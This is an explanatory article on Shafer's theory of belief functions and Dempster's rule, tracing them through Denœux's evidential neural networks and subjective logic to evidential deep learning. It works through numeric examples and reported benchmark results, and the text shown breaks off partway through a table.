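# Glenn Shafer's belief functions and evidential deep learning

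## Shafer's belief functions and Dempster's rule

The theory of belief functions, or Dempster–Shafer theory, is a mathematical framework for expressing how strongly evidence supports a claim and for combining evidence from several sources. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. It differs from ordinary probability theory mainly in letting a person leave part of their belief uncommitted to represent what they do not know. Machine learning researchers later borrowed this idea for classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of several classes, so that the output would show when there was too little evidence to decide. One result is evidential deep learning, a 2018 neural-network method that many later methods build on.

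The usual output of a neural classifier has no room for this. The network computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, softmax gives the output 0.5 and 0.5 for scores of 5 and 5 and also for scores of 0 and 0, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. So an output of 0.5 may mean that strong evidence for one class balances strong evidence for the other, or that there is hardly any evidence for either.

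Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in half of ten thousand tosses has aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss. Someone who has never seen the coin and suspects that it may be bent has epistemic uncertainty as well, yet both people might give heads a probability of one half. A Bayesian can record the difference by putting a second probability distribution over the coin's unknown chance of heads, whereas Shafer used belief functions.

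### From upper and lower probabilities to degrees of belief

Dempster started from the "fiducial" argument of the statistician R. A. Fisher. Suppose an instrument shows 20.3, and its error is random with a known distribution. Fisher proposed keeping the same distribution for the error after seeing the reading, which would give probabilities for the true value without assuming any beforehand. The argument needs continuous data. In several articles in the late 1960s, Dempster developed a version for discrete data that gives each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. He also proposed a rule for combining the results of independent observations.

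Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that he began studying these articles intensively in the summer of 1971 and that by autumn the calculus interested him more than the statistics did. He found the usual axioms of probability convincing for frequencies and games of chance, but not for degrees of belief. So he kept the word "probability" for objective chance, renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and applied them to evidence that involves no statistical model, such as testimony. His book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* came out in 1976.

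Few people took it up until August 1981, when Californian researchers presented three papers at an artificial intelligence conference in Vancouver, recommending the book's methods for reasoning under uncertainty in computer systems. Jeff Barnett of the aerospace company Northrop coined the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" in one of them. Shafer attributes the book's success partly to its simplicity and partly to how much it left undone: "My rules seemed newly made up; others could make up some more."

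### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a frame of discernment, written Θ, a list of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case under consideration. *InfoGatherer* (2026), which applies the theory to choosing the next question to ask, uses the frame {absent, mild, severe} for a patient's fever. For a classifier, the frame is the list of class labels.

A mass function m divides one unit of belief among the non-empty subsets of the frame. Unlike a probability distribution, it can assign mass to a set of several possibilities without dividing that mass among them. A nurse who feels a hot forehead might put 0.6 on {mild, severe}, 0.1 on {severe} and the remaining 0.3 on the whole frame, Θ. The 0.6 supports the claim that there is a fever without indicating how severe it is. The 0.3 is the ignorance mass, m(Θ), which supports no particular possibility.

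Two numbers for any set A follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all sets B that overlap A

Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass that implies A. Plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass that does not contradict A, which equals 1 − Bel(not A). In the example, "some fever" has belief 0.7 and plausibility 1. "Mild fever" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.9, because no mass is assigned specifically to it and only 0.1 contradicts it.

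Belief functions can distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nothing is known. Long experience of a fair coin corresponds to m(heads) = m(tails) = 0.5, with belief and plausibility both equal to 0.5. Having no information corresponds to m(Θ) = 1, so heads and tails each have belief 0 and plausibility 1. Complete ignorance also stays the same when the frame is divided differently, which is harder to achieve with probabilities. A uniform distribution gives "no fever" a probability of 1/2 over {fever, no fever} but 1/3 over {no fever, mild fever, severe fever}, even though the evidence hasn't changed. With m(Θ) = 1, the belief in "no fever" is 0 in both frames.

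Belief functions can require a lot of computation because any non-empty subset of the frame may carry mass. A frame of 3 possibilities has 7 such subsets, a frame of 10 has 1,023, and the number roughly doubles with each added possibility. Practical systems therefore restrict which sets may carry mass. *InfoGatherer* allows only single states, a few pairs and the whole frame.

Shafer's book also has a simple device for evidence from a source that may be faulty, called discounting. If the source deserves trust to degree α, multiply every mass by α and move what this frees to the whole frame:

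m′(A) = α·m(A) for every A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = α·m(Θ) + (1 − α)

Discounting the nurse's judgement with α = 0.5 halves the masses of 0.6 and 0.1 and raises the ignorance mass from 0.3 to 0.65. Discounting is much older than the theory of belief functions. In 1699 the English bishop George Hooper published rules for weighing testimony, including one for hearsay: if a witness of reliability 0.6 reports the words of a witness of reliability 0.8, the belief in the original statement should be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

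### Combining two witnesses

Dempster's rule, which combines mass functions from independent bodies of evidence, is also easiest to explain with Hooper's witnesses. Suppose one witness is reliable with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. Testimony from an unreliable witness carries no information, but it is not necessarily false. If the more reliable witness asserts A, then m₁(A) = 0.8 and m₁(Θ) = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to Θ rather than "not A" because uninformative testimony for A is not evidence against A.

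Suppose the other witness also asserts A, so that m₂(A) = 0.6 and m₂(Θ) = 0.4. The claim lacks support only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The combined belief in A is therefore 0.92, and the ignorance mass is 0.08.

For evidence of this simple form, which gives belief p to one claim and leaves the rest uncommitted, Shafer defined the weight of evidence as

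w = −log(1 − p)

When witnesses agree, their uncommitted parts multiply, so their weights add. With natural logarithms, the two witnesses have weights of about 1.61 and 0.92. The sum is 2.53, which converts back to a belief of 0.92, matching the second weight only by coincidence. The book began as an article about these weights, with an exposition of belief functions included only to explain them. In a foreword to a 1993 collection of papers on the theory, Shafer admitted his dismay that he still found it hard to interest anyone in the weights.

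Now let the second witness deny A. There are four cases, and multiplying the probabilities gives:

| | Second witness reliable (0.6) | Second witness unreliable (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **First witness reliable (0.8)** | A and not A: impossible, 0.48 | A, 0.32 |
| **First witness unreliable (0.2)** | not A, 0.12 | no information, 0.08 |

Two reliable witnesses cannot contradict each other, so the top left case did not happen. Its probability, 0.48, is the conflict κ. Dempster's rule discards this case and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.52. The result is 0.62 for A, 0.23 for not A and 0.15 for ignorance. The belief in A is 0.62, and the plausibility of A is 0.77.

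The general rule does the same for any two mass functions on one frame. Each mass of one multiplies each mass of the other, and the product goes to the intersection of the two sets:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B)·m₂(C) / (1 − κ), over all B and C whose intersection is A

κ = Σ m₁(B)·m₂(C), over all B and C that have no element in common

*FNBT* (2025), a paper on fusing information from sources with different frames, points out that the rule does not apply when κ = 1, the limiting case in which the contradiction is total. The final masses also do not show κ, so somebody who sees only 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 cannot tell that nearly half of the original mass was in contradiction.

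### What the numbers mean

Shafer rejects the interpretation that a belief of 0.62 in A means the true probability of A is at least 0.62. To paraphrase lecture slides from NC State (2022), Dempster thought in terms of bounds on probabilities, while Shafer saw a belief function as something in its own right, whatever bounds it may or may not imply.

Shafer gave his positive account in "Constructive probability" (Shafer, 1981), which he wrote after the psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky pressed him to say what scale he was measuring belief on. He answered that one assesses evidence by comparing it with a canonical example, an imaginary case in which the chances are known. The example is a witness of known reliability for simple evidence, and a coded message for evidence in general. Someone draws a code at random, with probability p_i for code i, and sends a message in it. The recipient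 does not see which code was drawn, but can work out that the message means A_i if it was code i. He therefore commits p_i of his belief to A_i and to nothing more specific. This comparison differs from the Bayesian one in that chance governs what the message means, not whether A is true.

Suppose a message means "Ann or Ben did it" under one code and "Carl did it" under another, and each code has probability 0.5. Ben then turns out to have an alibi. The alibi has no bearing on which code was drawn, so Dempster's rule moves the 0.5 belief in {Ann, Ben} to Ann and leaves 0.5 on Carl.

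The answer changes if we read the same numbers as bounds. Before the alibi, Carl's guilt has a probability of 0.5, and Ann and Ben share the other 0.5 in an unknown proportion. Once the alibi rules out Ben, Ann's probability can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and Carl's between 0.5 and 1. Ann's is close to 0 if nearly all of the shared 0.5 was Ben's. The philosopher Peter Williams and later the statistician Peter Walley developed theories that treat the numbers this way. Shafer considers these theories legitimate but different from his own, with different canonical examples.

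Much later, Shafer added an interpretation in terms of bets. Someone who gives a witness a 0.8 probability of being reliable believes that an opponent betting at the corresponding odds, four to one, has no simple strategy that will multiply the money he risks by a large factor. Turning this probability into a belief function means believing that no such strategy will succeed even after the opponent has heard the testimony. Shafer notes that the emphasis on "continuing to believe" known chances brought him back close to where Dempster had begun.

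### The objection from independence

Dempster's rule requires independent bodies of evidence, and treating dependent evidence as independent can seriously overstate belief. Counting one witness of reliability 0.6 twice raises the belief to 0.84, and counting the same witness five times raises it to about 0.99, even though there is no new information.

In his book, Shafer requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" but appeals to intuition instead of giving a formal test of distinctness. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent. In probability theory, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities.

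Shafer answers that Bayesians make the same judgement without noticing it. Under Bayesian conditioning, a person who learns B replaces the probability of A with P(A and B)/P(B). When A was already settled before the news of B arrived, this is sound only if, beyond B being true, the arrival of the news did not depend on A. If an informant chose to mention B because of how A turned out, the formula would give a wrong answer. Shafer points out that the probability calculus has no check for this, so the person using it has to judge whether the assumption holds.

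This seems right in principle, but it leaves a practical gap. A Bayesian who suspects that two witnesses have talked to each other can write down a joint distribution in which their errors are correlated, but Dempster's rule cannot represent partial dependence. Shafer advised re-sorting the evidence into independent items, for example by treating the witnesses' common source as a separate item. He showed how to do this in a 1984 paper that an artificial intelligence conference rejected and that appeared in print only in 2016. The method requires a person who understands where the evidence came from. It is reasonable to expect this understanding from a detective or an auditor, but it is much harder to supply for the thousands of features that a neural network computes from one photograph.

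### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known criticism of Dempster's rule came from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, who reviewed Shafer's book in *AI Magazine* in 1984. In the usual version of his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and divides by 0.0001, which gives the tumour a belief of 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

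Shafer answers Seidenfeld at some length in his retrospective but does not mention this example, though others have replied to it. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a software package that computes with belief functions, cites a 2005 paper in which Rolf Haenni attributed the surprising result to how Zadeh modelled the situation. The tutorial remodels the situation as a small network and gets a result that matches the "disjunctive" rule, which assigns each product to the union of two sets instead of their intersection. That rule is suitable when at least one source is right but nobody knows which. With the numbers above, it puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" and only 0.0001 on the tumour alone, which is roughly what a sensible listener would conclude.

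The fault lies in how the example models the doctors. The first doctor assigns no mass to ignorance and none to concussion, so he has declared concussion impossible. The second has done the same with meningitis. If both are infallible, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. Bayes's rule gives the same answer when the doctors' numbers are used as likelihoods with even prior odds, so the example hardly favours the Bayesian side. Shafer always reserves some mass for the unreliability of his own witnesses. If each doctor is discounted with α = 0.9, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion, 0.01 for the tumour and 0.05 for ignorance.

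So the defenders have the better argument about where the error lies, but Zadeh still found a real hazard. Even with α = 0.9999, which allows each doctor one failure in ten thousand, the rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.34. The rule is only safe when the masses from each source reflect that source's fallibility, and it provides no way to check whether they do. Discounting needs a reliability figure from elsewhere. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) still takes the counterintuitive results under high conflict as its motivation. There are also many rival rules, including Ronald Yager's, which moves the conflicting mass to Θ.

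### Shafer's later distance from the theory

Shafer saw belief functions as a way to build an argument from evidence, which might or might not persuade. He never held that rational people must reason with them. When Tversky asked him whether his rules described how people think or prescribed how they should, he said they did neither and gave this account instead. In his 2016 retrospective, he compares the calculus to a tool in a toolbox or a medicine in a pharmacy, which may be right for a problem and still fail.

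Shafer writes there that he had done little work directly on belief functions since the 1980s, because by the end of that decade he felt he was repeating himself. He turned to causality, and then worked with Vladimir Vovk on conformal prediction and a theory of probability based on betting games. He followed work on belief functions from a distance and was pleased to see the field grow. He singled out Thierry Denœux, of the university of technology at Compiègne in France, for the breadth of the applications he and his students had explored.

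The book turned fifty in 2026, apparently without public comment from Shafer. The *Curriculum Vitae for Glenn Shafer* (July 2026) records that he retired from teaching in 2025 and last gave a talk with the theory in its title in August 2021. His newest article, *On Testing by Imaginary Betting* (July 2026), is about statistical testing. No title in the CV mentions evidential deep learning.

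## Denœux's neural networks that combine evidence

Mass functions have to be assigned before Dempster's rule can combine them. In Shafer's examples, a person assigns them by judging how far to trust each witness. A classifier has to get them from data, and in 1995 Thierry Denœux proposed treating each example whose class is known as a piece of evidence about the class of a new input. The input probably belongs to the same class as the examples it resembles, and a closer resemblance is stronger evidence.

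His first version was a nearest-neighbour rule, in which each of the training examples closest to the input gives evidence for its own class. He presented the evidential neural network at a conference in the same year and described it in full in a 2000 article. It condenses the training examples into a smaller number of learned prototypes, so it doesn't have to compare every input with the whole training set.

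### From distance to ignorance

The network receives an input as a list of numbers, its features, which mark a point in space. Each prototype is another point in the same space. A prototype at distance d from the input supports its own class to the degree

s = β·exp(−γd²)

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the support at distance zero, and γ controls how quickly the support fades with distance. The prototype's mass function assigns s to its class and the remaining 1 − s to the whole frame. This is what Shafer calls discounting, and the discount grows with the distance between the input and the prototype. If a prototype belongs partly to several classes, the network divides s among them. It then combines the mass functions of all the prototypes by Dempster's rule.

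Take one prototype of class A and one of class B, both with β = 0.9 and γ = 1. An input at distance 0.5 from A and 0.9 from B gets supports of about 0.7 and 0.4. The products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for A, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the frame and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for the conflict. Dividing the first three by 0.72 gives the top row of this table:

| Input | Support for A | Support for B | m(A) | m(B) | m(Θ) | κ |
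|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Far from both | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| Very close to both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The distant input lies 1.7 from A and 1.95 from B. Both supports are almost zero, so each prototype leaves nearly all its mass on the frame, and so does their combination. Denœux (2002), in *Case-based classification*, presents the contrast between the last two rows as a main reason for using belief functions. Ignorance means the input is unlike all the training examples, and conflict means it is like examples of different classes.

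Training adjusts the positions of the prototypes, their class memberships, and β and γ. *Classification and clustering* (Denœux, 2019) gives a typical objective, which is the squared difference between the plausibility of each class and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), plus a penalty on the sum of the β values. The penalty weakens prototypes the network doesn't need. The method was competitive with others of its time. On vowels from speakers absent from the training data, Denœux reported an error rate of 37% with 44 prototypes, compared with 44% for the nearest-neighbour method and 49% for an ordinary neural network.

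The method assumes that distance between features reflects the differences that matter. If a network has learned features only for telling cats from dogs, it may place a fox close to a dog prototype and so assign little mass to ignorance. Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) faced a milder form of this dependence in *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*. They used the prototype network on the records and clinical notes of intensive-care patients, and added training objectives for the feature extractors because the evidence layer works better with good features.

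The combination also treats every prototype as an independent source of evidence, although training derives them all from one dataset. Twenty prototypes of the same class that each give a support of 0.05 leave an ignorance mass of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The ignorance mass at a given distance therefore depends partly on how many prototypes the designer chose.

### Logistic regression as combination of evidence

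Denœux later found that ordinary classifiers already perform a version of this calculation. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, starts with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With two classes, let feature x_j contribute

w_j = b_j·x_j + a_j

If w_j is positive, treat it as a weight of evidence for the first class, and if it is negative, treat its size as a weight of evidence for the second. Weights of evidence add under Dempster's rule, so all the features together give a total w⁺ for the first class and w⁻ for the second. Evidence for one class reduces the plausibility of the other, which makes the two plausibilities proportional to exp(−w⁻) and exp(−w⁺). Scaling them to sum to one gives the first class the probability

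p = exp(−w⁻) / (exp(−w⁻) + exp(−w⁺)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w⁺ − w⁻)))

This is exactly the logistic regression formula. The same holds for softmax with any number of classes, if a negative contribution counts as evidence for "any class but this one". Most neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, so their output probabilities are also normalised plausibilities, computed from the features in the last hidden layer.

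The probability depends only on the difference between w⁺ and w⁻, whereas the mass function depends on both values. If both are 0, all the mass is on the frame. If both are 3, each class has a mass of 0.49 and the frame has only 0.03.

Denœux illustrated this with data on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack. The model used only age and LDL cholesterol. In the fitted model, an age above about 50 is evidence for a heart attack and a lower age is evidence against it. The cut-off for cholesterol is about 6.87. A man near both cut-offs gets a high ignorance mass, while a young man with high cholesterol gets high conflict. Choosing the more plausible class gave an error rate of 31.4%. Denœux also tried a cautious rule that names a single class only if the belief in that class exceeds the plausibility of the other. This cut the errors to 12.0% of all cases but left 42.2% undecided.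 Tossing a coin for the undecided cases would bring the error rate to 33.1%, so the model could do little better than chance on them. He did not compare this rule with abstaining whenever the probability is near 0.5.

Training determines each b_j but only the sum of the a_j, because the probabilities depend on nothing else. Dividing that sum among the features in different ways changes the mass functions but not the probabilities. Denœux chooses the division that makes the squared weights of evidence as small as possible over the training data, on the principle that one should commit to no more than the evidence requires. This convention is sensible, but the data alone do not determine how much of the uncertainty is ignorance.

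The ignorance mass here also does not indicate unfamiliar inputs, as it does with prototypes. The weights grow with the feature values, so if someone mistyped a patient's age as 500, the classifier would treat it as overwhelming evidence of a heart attack. With many features, the ignorance mass may be close to zero. In Denoeux (2023), *Introduction to the evclass package*, a guide to his software, a logistic regression with 33 features assigns a mass of less than 0.000004 to the frame for each of the five cases shown. The mathematical result is correct and helps to explain what a classifier computes, but it does not give an ordinary softmax network a way to detect its own ignorance.

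### Answering with a set of classes

The 2000 network worked on features chosen in advance. In *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021) attached this network to convolutional layers, which learn features from raw images or other signals. A "Dempster–Shafer layer" then compares the features with prototypes and combines the masses, and a final layer chooses an answer, which may be a set of classes. Training adjusts the features and the prototypes together.

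The final layer chooses a class or a set of classes by expected utility. A correct single class has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. A set that contains the true class has a utility in between, which depends on a tolerance γ set by the user (unrelated to the γ in the distance formula). With three classes and a tolerance of 0.8, a correct pair has a utility of 0.8 and the whole frame about 0.68. Suppose the masses are 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for the frame {cat, dog, horse}. A pessimistic user, who assumes the worst about the mass on the frame, expects 0.5 from "cat", 0.72 from "cat or dog" and 0.68 from the whole frame, so the network answers "cat or dog". If the frame held 0.9 of the mass, the best answer would be the whole frame, which means declining to classify.

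The mass function in this example has no mass on the set {cat, dog}. The prototype network assigns mass only to single classes and to the frame. This keeps the computation small but gives up much of what Shafer's theory allows. The pair {cat, dog} comes from the utilities, and one could apply the same utilities to ordinary probabilities.

Tong and colleagues made that comparison on three datasets: CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes; UrbanSound 8K, which has 8,732 recordings of city noises; and SemEval-2010 Task 8, which has 10,717 examples of semantic relations such as cause and effect. The new layers made little difference when the classifier had to assign each example to a single class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 89.8% with one feature extractor and from 93.5% to 93.6% with another, but fell from 99.2% to 99.1% with the strongest. The gains on the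 other datasets were about one percentage point.

Set-valued answers had a larger effect. At a tolerance of 0.8, the evidential classifier answered with a set for 14% of the photographs, 29% of the sounds and 28% of the semantic relations. Its average utility on CIFAR-10 rose markedly as the tolerance increased towards 0.9, while the ordinary networks gained little until the tolerance was even higher. At 0.7, however, the evidential versions did worse than the ordinary ones because they gave sets for images that they would have classified correctly with a single label.

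The experiments also included images from outside the ten classes. Unlike the ordinary networks, the evidential classifiers assigned many of these images to the whole frame at tolerances between 0.7 and 0.9. They rejected more handwritten digits than photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes. A method based on distance would be expected to do this, since digits look nothing like the training photographs, but a warning would be most useful in the less obvious cases.

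The standard ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes, so if an answer can be any set of classes, the number of possible answers has more than 300 digits. *An Evidential Deep Network Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory for Large Dataset* extends the approach to problems of this size by merging the mass functions of several convolutional networks with Dempster's rule. Its algorithm finds the best set among K classes in a number of steps proportional to K·log K, about as many as it takes to sort them.

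Medical imaging is now a main application. In the July talk *Evidential Machine Learning*, Denœux (2026) described a network that marks lymphoma in scans of 173 patients and assigns an ignorance mass to every point of the image. Its overlap with the doctors' markings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.846, compared with 0.753 for the same kind of network without the evidence layer and 0.825 for the best alternative. These scores measure only how well the network marks tumours, so they do not show whether the ignorance mass is high where the network is wrong.

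### Conflict, gradients and Yager's rule

All these networks divide by 1 − κ when they combine evidence, the step behind Zadeh's example of the two doctors. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, a paper from October, argues that the division also causes trouble in training. A network learns by changing each parameter in proportion to a derivative, the rate at which the error responds to that parameter. Write q(A) for the mass that falls on A before the division, so that m(A) = q(A)/(1 − κ). The derivative with respect to a mass m₁(B) from one source is then

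∂m(A)/∂m₁(B) = [1/(1 − κ)]·∂q(A)/∂m₁(B) + [q(A)/(1 − κ)²]·∂κ/∂m₁(B)

When the sources contradict each other almost completely, 1 − κ is close to zero and the derivative can become very large. Despite the squared term, the derivative grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − κ), because q(A) cannot exceed 1 − κ. When two sources put equal masses on different classes, Sulc finds that the largest derivative is 1.33 at κ = 0.25 and about 5,000 at κ = 0.9998.

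Yager's rule, from 1987, avoids the division. It keeps the products as they are and adds the conflict to the ignorance mass:

m(Θ) = m₁(Θ)·m₂(Θ) + κ

For the input with supports of 0.7 and 0.4, this gives 0.42 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.46 for ignorance, where Dempster's rule gave 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25. No derivative of the combined masses can exceed 1. But the ignorance mass now mixes missing evidence with contradictory evidence, which Denœux had kept separate, so a user also needs κ to tell them apart. With three or more sources, the result also depends on the order of combination, though in Sulc's tests on CIFAR-10 no image changed class when the order changed.

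It is less clear how often the gradient problem occurs in practice. For 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average conflict of 0.75, Sulc measured gradients seven times larger under Dempster's rule. But the average conflict on the CIFAR-10 test images was only 0.022. A network using Dempster's rule, with a safeguard that kept 1 − κ from falling below 10⁻⁸, reached nearly the same accuracy as the Yager version.

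### Sulc's comparison on CIFAR-10

Sulc's network uses three small output layers, or "heads", instead of prototypes. The heads take the same features as input, and each produces a mass function using the formula of evidential deep learning (EDL). Yager's or Dempster's rule then combines the three mass functions. Sulc trained each method five times from different random starting points and tested whether its uncertainty score was higher for images from seven other sources, including CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and pure noise.

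The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mean AUROC (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 94.20% | 0.043 | 0.954 ± 0.002 |
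| Dempster's rule | 94.26% | 0.042 | 0.912 ± 0.012 |
| EDL | 94.04% | 0.050 | 0.895 ± 0.031 |
| Softmax, energy score | 94.33% | 0.036 | 0.863 ± 0.056 |
| Yager's rule | 94.33% | 0.036 | 0.860 ± 0.055 |
| Softmax, highest probability | 94.33% | 0.036 | 0.653 ± 0.033 |

The ensemble, which pools the predictions of five separately trained ordinary networks, clearly scored highest, but it takes about five times as much computation to run. Dempster's rule scored higher than Yager's despite the problems with its gradients, but its lead over EDL is small compared with the variation between runs. Both softmax rows compute other scores from the Yager network's outputs, so they don't show how a separately trained softmax classifier would perform.

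Sulc's main argument for Yager's rule rests on a different test, which measures whether the ignorance mass rises on inputs that people disagree about. About 50 people labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. The rank correlation between the ignorance mass and their disagreement was nearly the same under Yager's rule (0.278) and Dempster's (0.263). On the most disputed tenth of the images, though, the average ignorance mass was much larger under Yager's rule (0.044) than under Dempster's (0.005). On 1,514 pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, Yager's ignorance mass had a correlation of 0.346 with disagreement, but the entropy (spread) of ordinary softmax probabilities did better, at 0.390. These results come from a single training run.

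Sulc takes the larger values as a sign that Yager's ignorance mass can be read as an amount without adjustment. That seems generous, since the mass averages only 4% on the images people disagree about most. Disagreement over a blurred photograph is also largely aleatoric, because more training images would not make the photograph sharper. The test therefore mostly measures sensitivity to ambiguity, which Yager's rule counts as ignorance by design.

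Sulc also tried to have the network learn how far to discount each head, which would have supplied the reliability figures that Shafer left to human judgement, but this failed. When he fed one head features corrupted with random noise, that head got the lowest reliability in all three runs, but the learned reliabilities stayed above 0.9999, so the discount had no practical effect. He thinks this is because the heads normally share the same features and seldom disagree enough to give a useful signal, and he suggests trying independent sources.

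Medical scans come closer to that. In the networks that Denœux described in July, each type of scan has its own evidence layer and a learned reliability for each class. For lymphoma, the reliabilities were 0.996 for PET scans, which show metabolic activity, and 0.975 for CT scans, which show anatomy. For healthy background, they were 0.999 and 0.863. Discounting the evidence from each type of scan according to these reliabilities and then combining it gave an overlap score of 0.811, compared with 0.805 for an evidential network that took both scans as a single input.

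## Subjective logic and the evidential deep learning of 2018

Denœux's networks compute an ignorance mass by combining many small pieces of evidence. In evidential deep learning (EDL), one network outputs the ignorance mass directly, without a combination step. The formula for this mass comes from subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang introduced in 1997 and which is related to Shafer's theory.

### Opinions and counts

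In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), Jøsang uses the word "opinion" for a belief about a yes-or-no question. An opinion has a belief b that the answer is yes, a disbelief d that it is no, and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. In Shafer's terms, these are the masses on "yes", on "no" and on the whole frame. Jøsang adds a fourth number, a, which he later called the base rate: the probability of "yes" in the absence of evidence. It turns an opinion into a single probability:

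P = b + a·u

Jøsang illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The mass is therefore 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The opinion about red has belief b = 1/3 and uncertainty u = 0, while the opinion about black has b = 0 and u = 2/3. With a base rate of a = 1/2 for black, both colours have a probability of 1/3, yet Ellsberg reported that most people would rather bet on red. Jøsang's ranking of opinions also puts red first, because it places the less uncertain of two equally probable opinions higher.

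So far this is Shafer's theory with a base rate added. The larger change is a rule that derives opinions from counts. After n observations, of which r are positive and s negative,

b = r/(n + 2)

d = s/(n + 2)

u = 2/(n + 2)

Seven successes and one failure give b = 0.7, d = 0.1 and u = 0.2, and with a base rate of one half the probability of success is 0.8. The same counts define a beta distribution, a standard Bayesian description of what someone knows about an unknown chance after some trials. The uncertainty u now depends only on the number of observations, whichever answer they favour.

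### The dispute over combining opinions

Subjective logic also has its own way of combining independent sources. It converts two opinions into counts, adds them, and converts the total back into an opinion. For belief and uncertainty, the result is

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object that the first formula omits the product b₁b₂. This product represents the case in which both sources support the claim, and omitting it treats agreement the same way as conflict, which they call "totally illogical".

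The two witnesses of reliability 0.8 and 0.6 show what the objection amounts to:

| | Dempster's rule | Jøsang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Both assert A** | A 0.92, ignorance 0.08 | A 0.85, ignorance 0.15 |
| **The second denies A** | A 0.62, not A 0.23, ignorance 0.15 | A 0.62, not A 0.23, ignorance 0.15 |

Jøsang's rule leaves the same ignorance whether the second witness confirms or contradicts the first. That makes sense for pooled observations, because the two opinions correspond to 8 and 3 observations, and 11 observations give u = 2/13 = 0.15 whatever their outcomes. It does not make sense for witnesses whose reliabilities are known, where Dempster's 0.08 is the right answer.

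Dezert and colleagues also point out that the conversion between opinions and beta distributions has changed. An opinion with b = 0.7 and u = 0.2 gives a first beta parameter of 4.5 under the 1997 formula and 8 under a later one. They conclude that they cannot recommend subjective logic for combining information.

In *Categories of Belief Fusion*, Jøsang (2018) answers critics in general by arguing that no single rule suits every situation, though he does not cite this criticism. He recommends adding counts for independent sources, averaging for jurors, who have all watched the same trial, and Dempster's rule for fixed constraints. If the numbers from Zadeh's doctors instead describe which films two friends are willing to see, Dempster's rule sensibly picks the one film that neither has ruled out. The principle is sound, but Jøsang's example for adding counts is independent witnesses to a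 crime, where his rule is hardest to defend if the witnesses' numbers are reliabilities.

EDL does not use these rules, so this part of the dispute hardly affects it, but the question of how to convert counts into uncertainty does affect it.

### From counts to a Dirichlet distribution

With more than two classes, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. For K classes it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and the density at a list p₁, …, p_K is proportional to

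p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

If every parameter is 1, all lists are equally likely. As the parameters grow, the distribution concentrates around its mean.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, let a neural network supply the counts. Lance Kaplan, of the US Army Research Laboratory, knew subjective logic well: he was a co-author of Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues (2015), who used it to generalise Bayesian networks. If e_k is the network's evidence for class k, then

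α_k = e_k + 1

S = Σ α_k

b_k = e_k / S

u = K / S

The beliefs and u add up to 1. The probability that the classifier reports for class k is the mean of the distribution, α_k/S, which equals b_k + u/K. Three outputs for a problem with three classes show how this works:

| Parameters | Evidence | Probabilities | u | Standard deviation of the first probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
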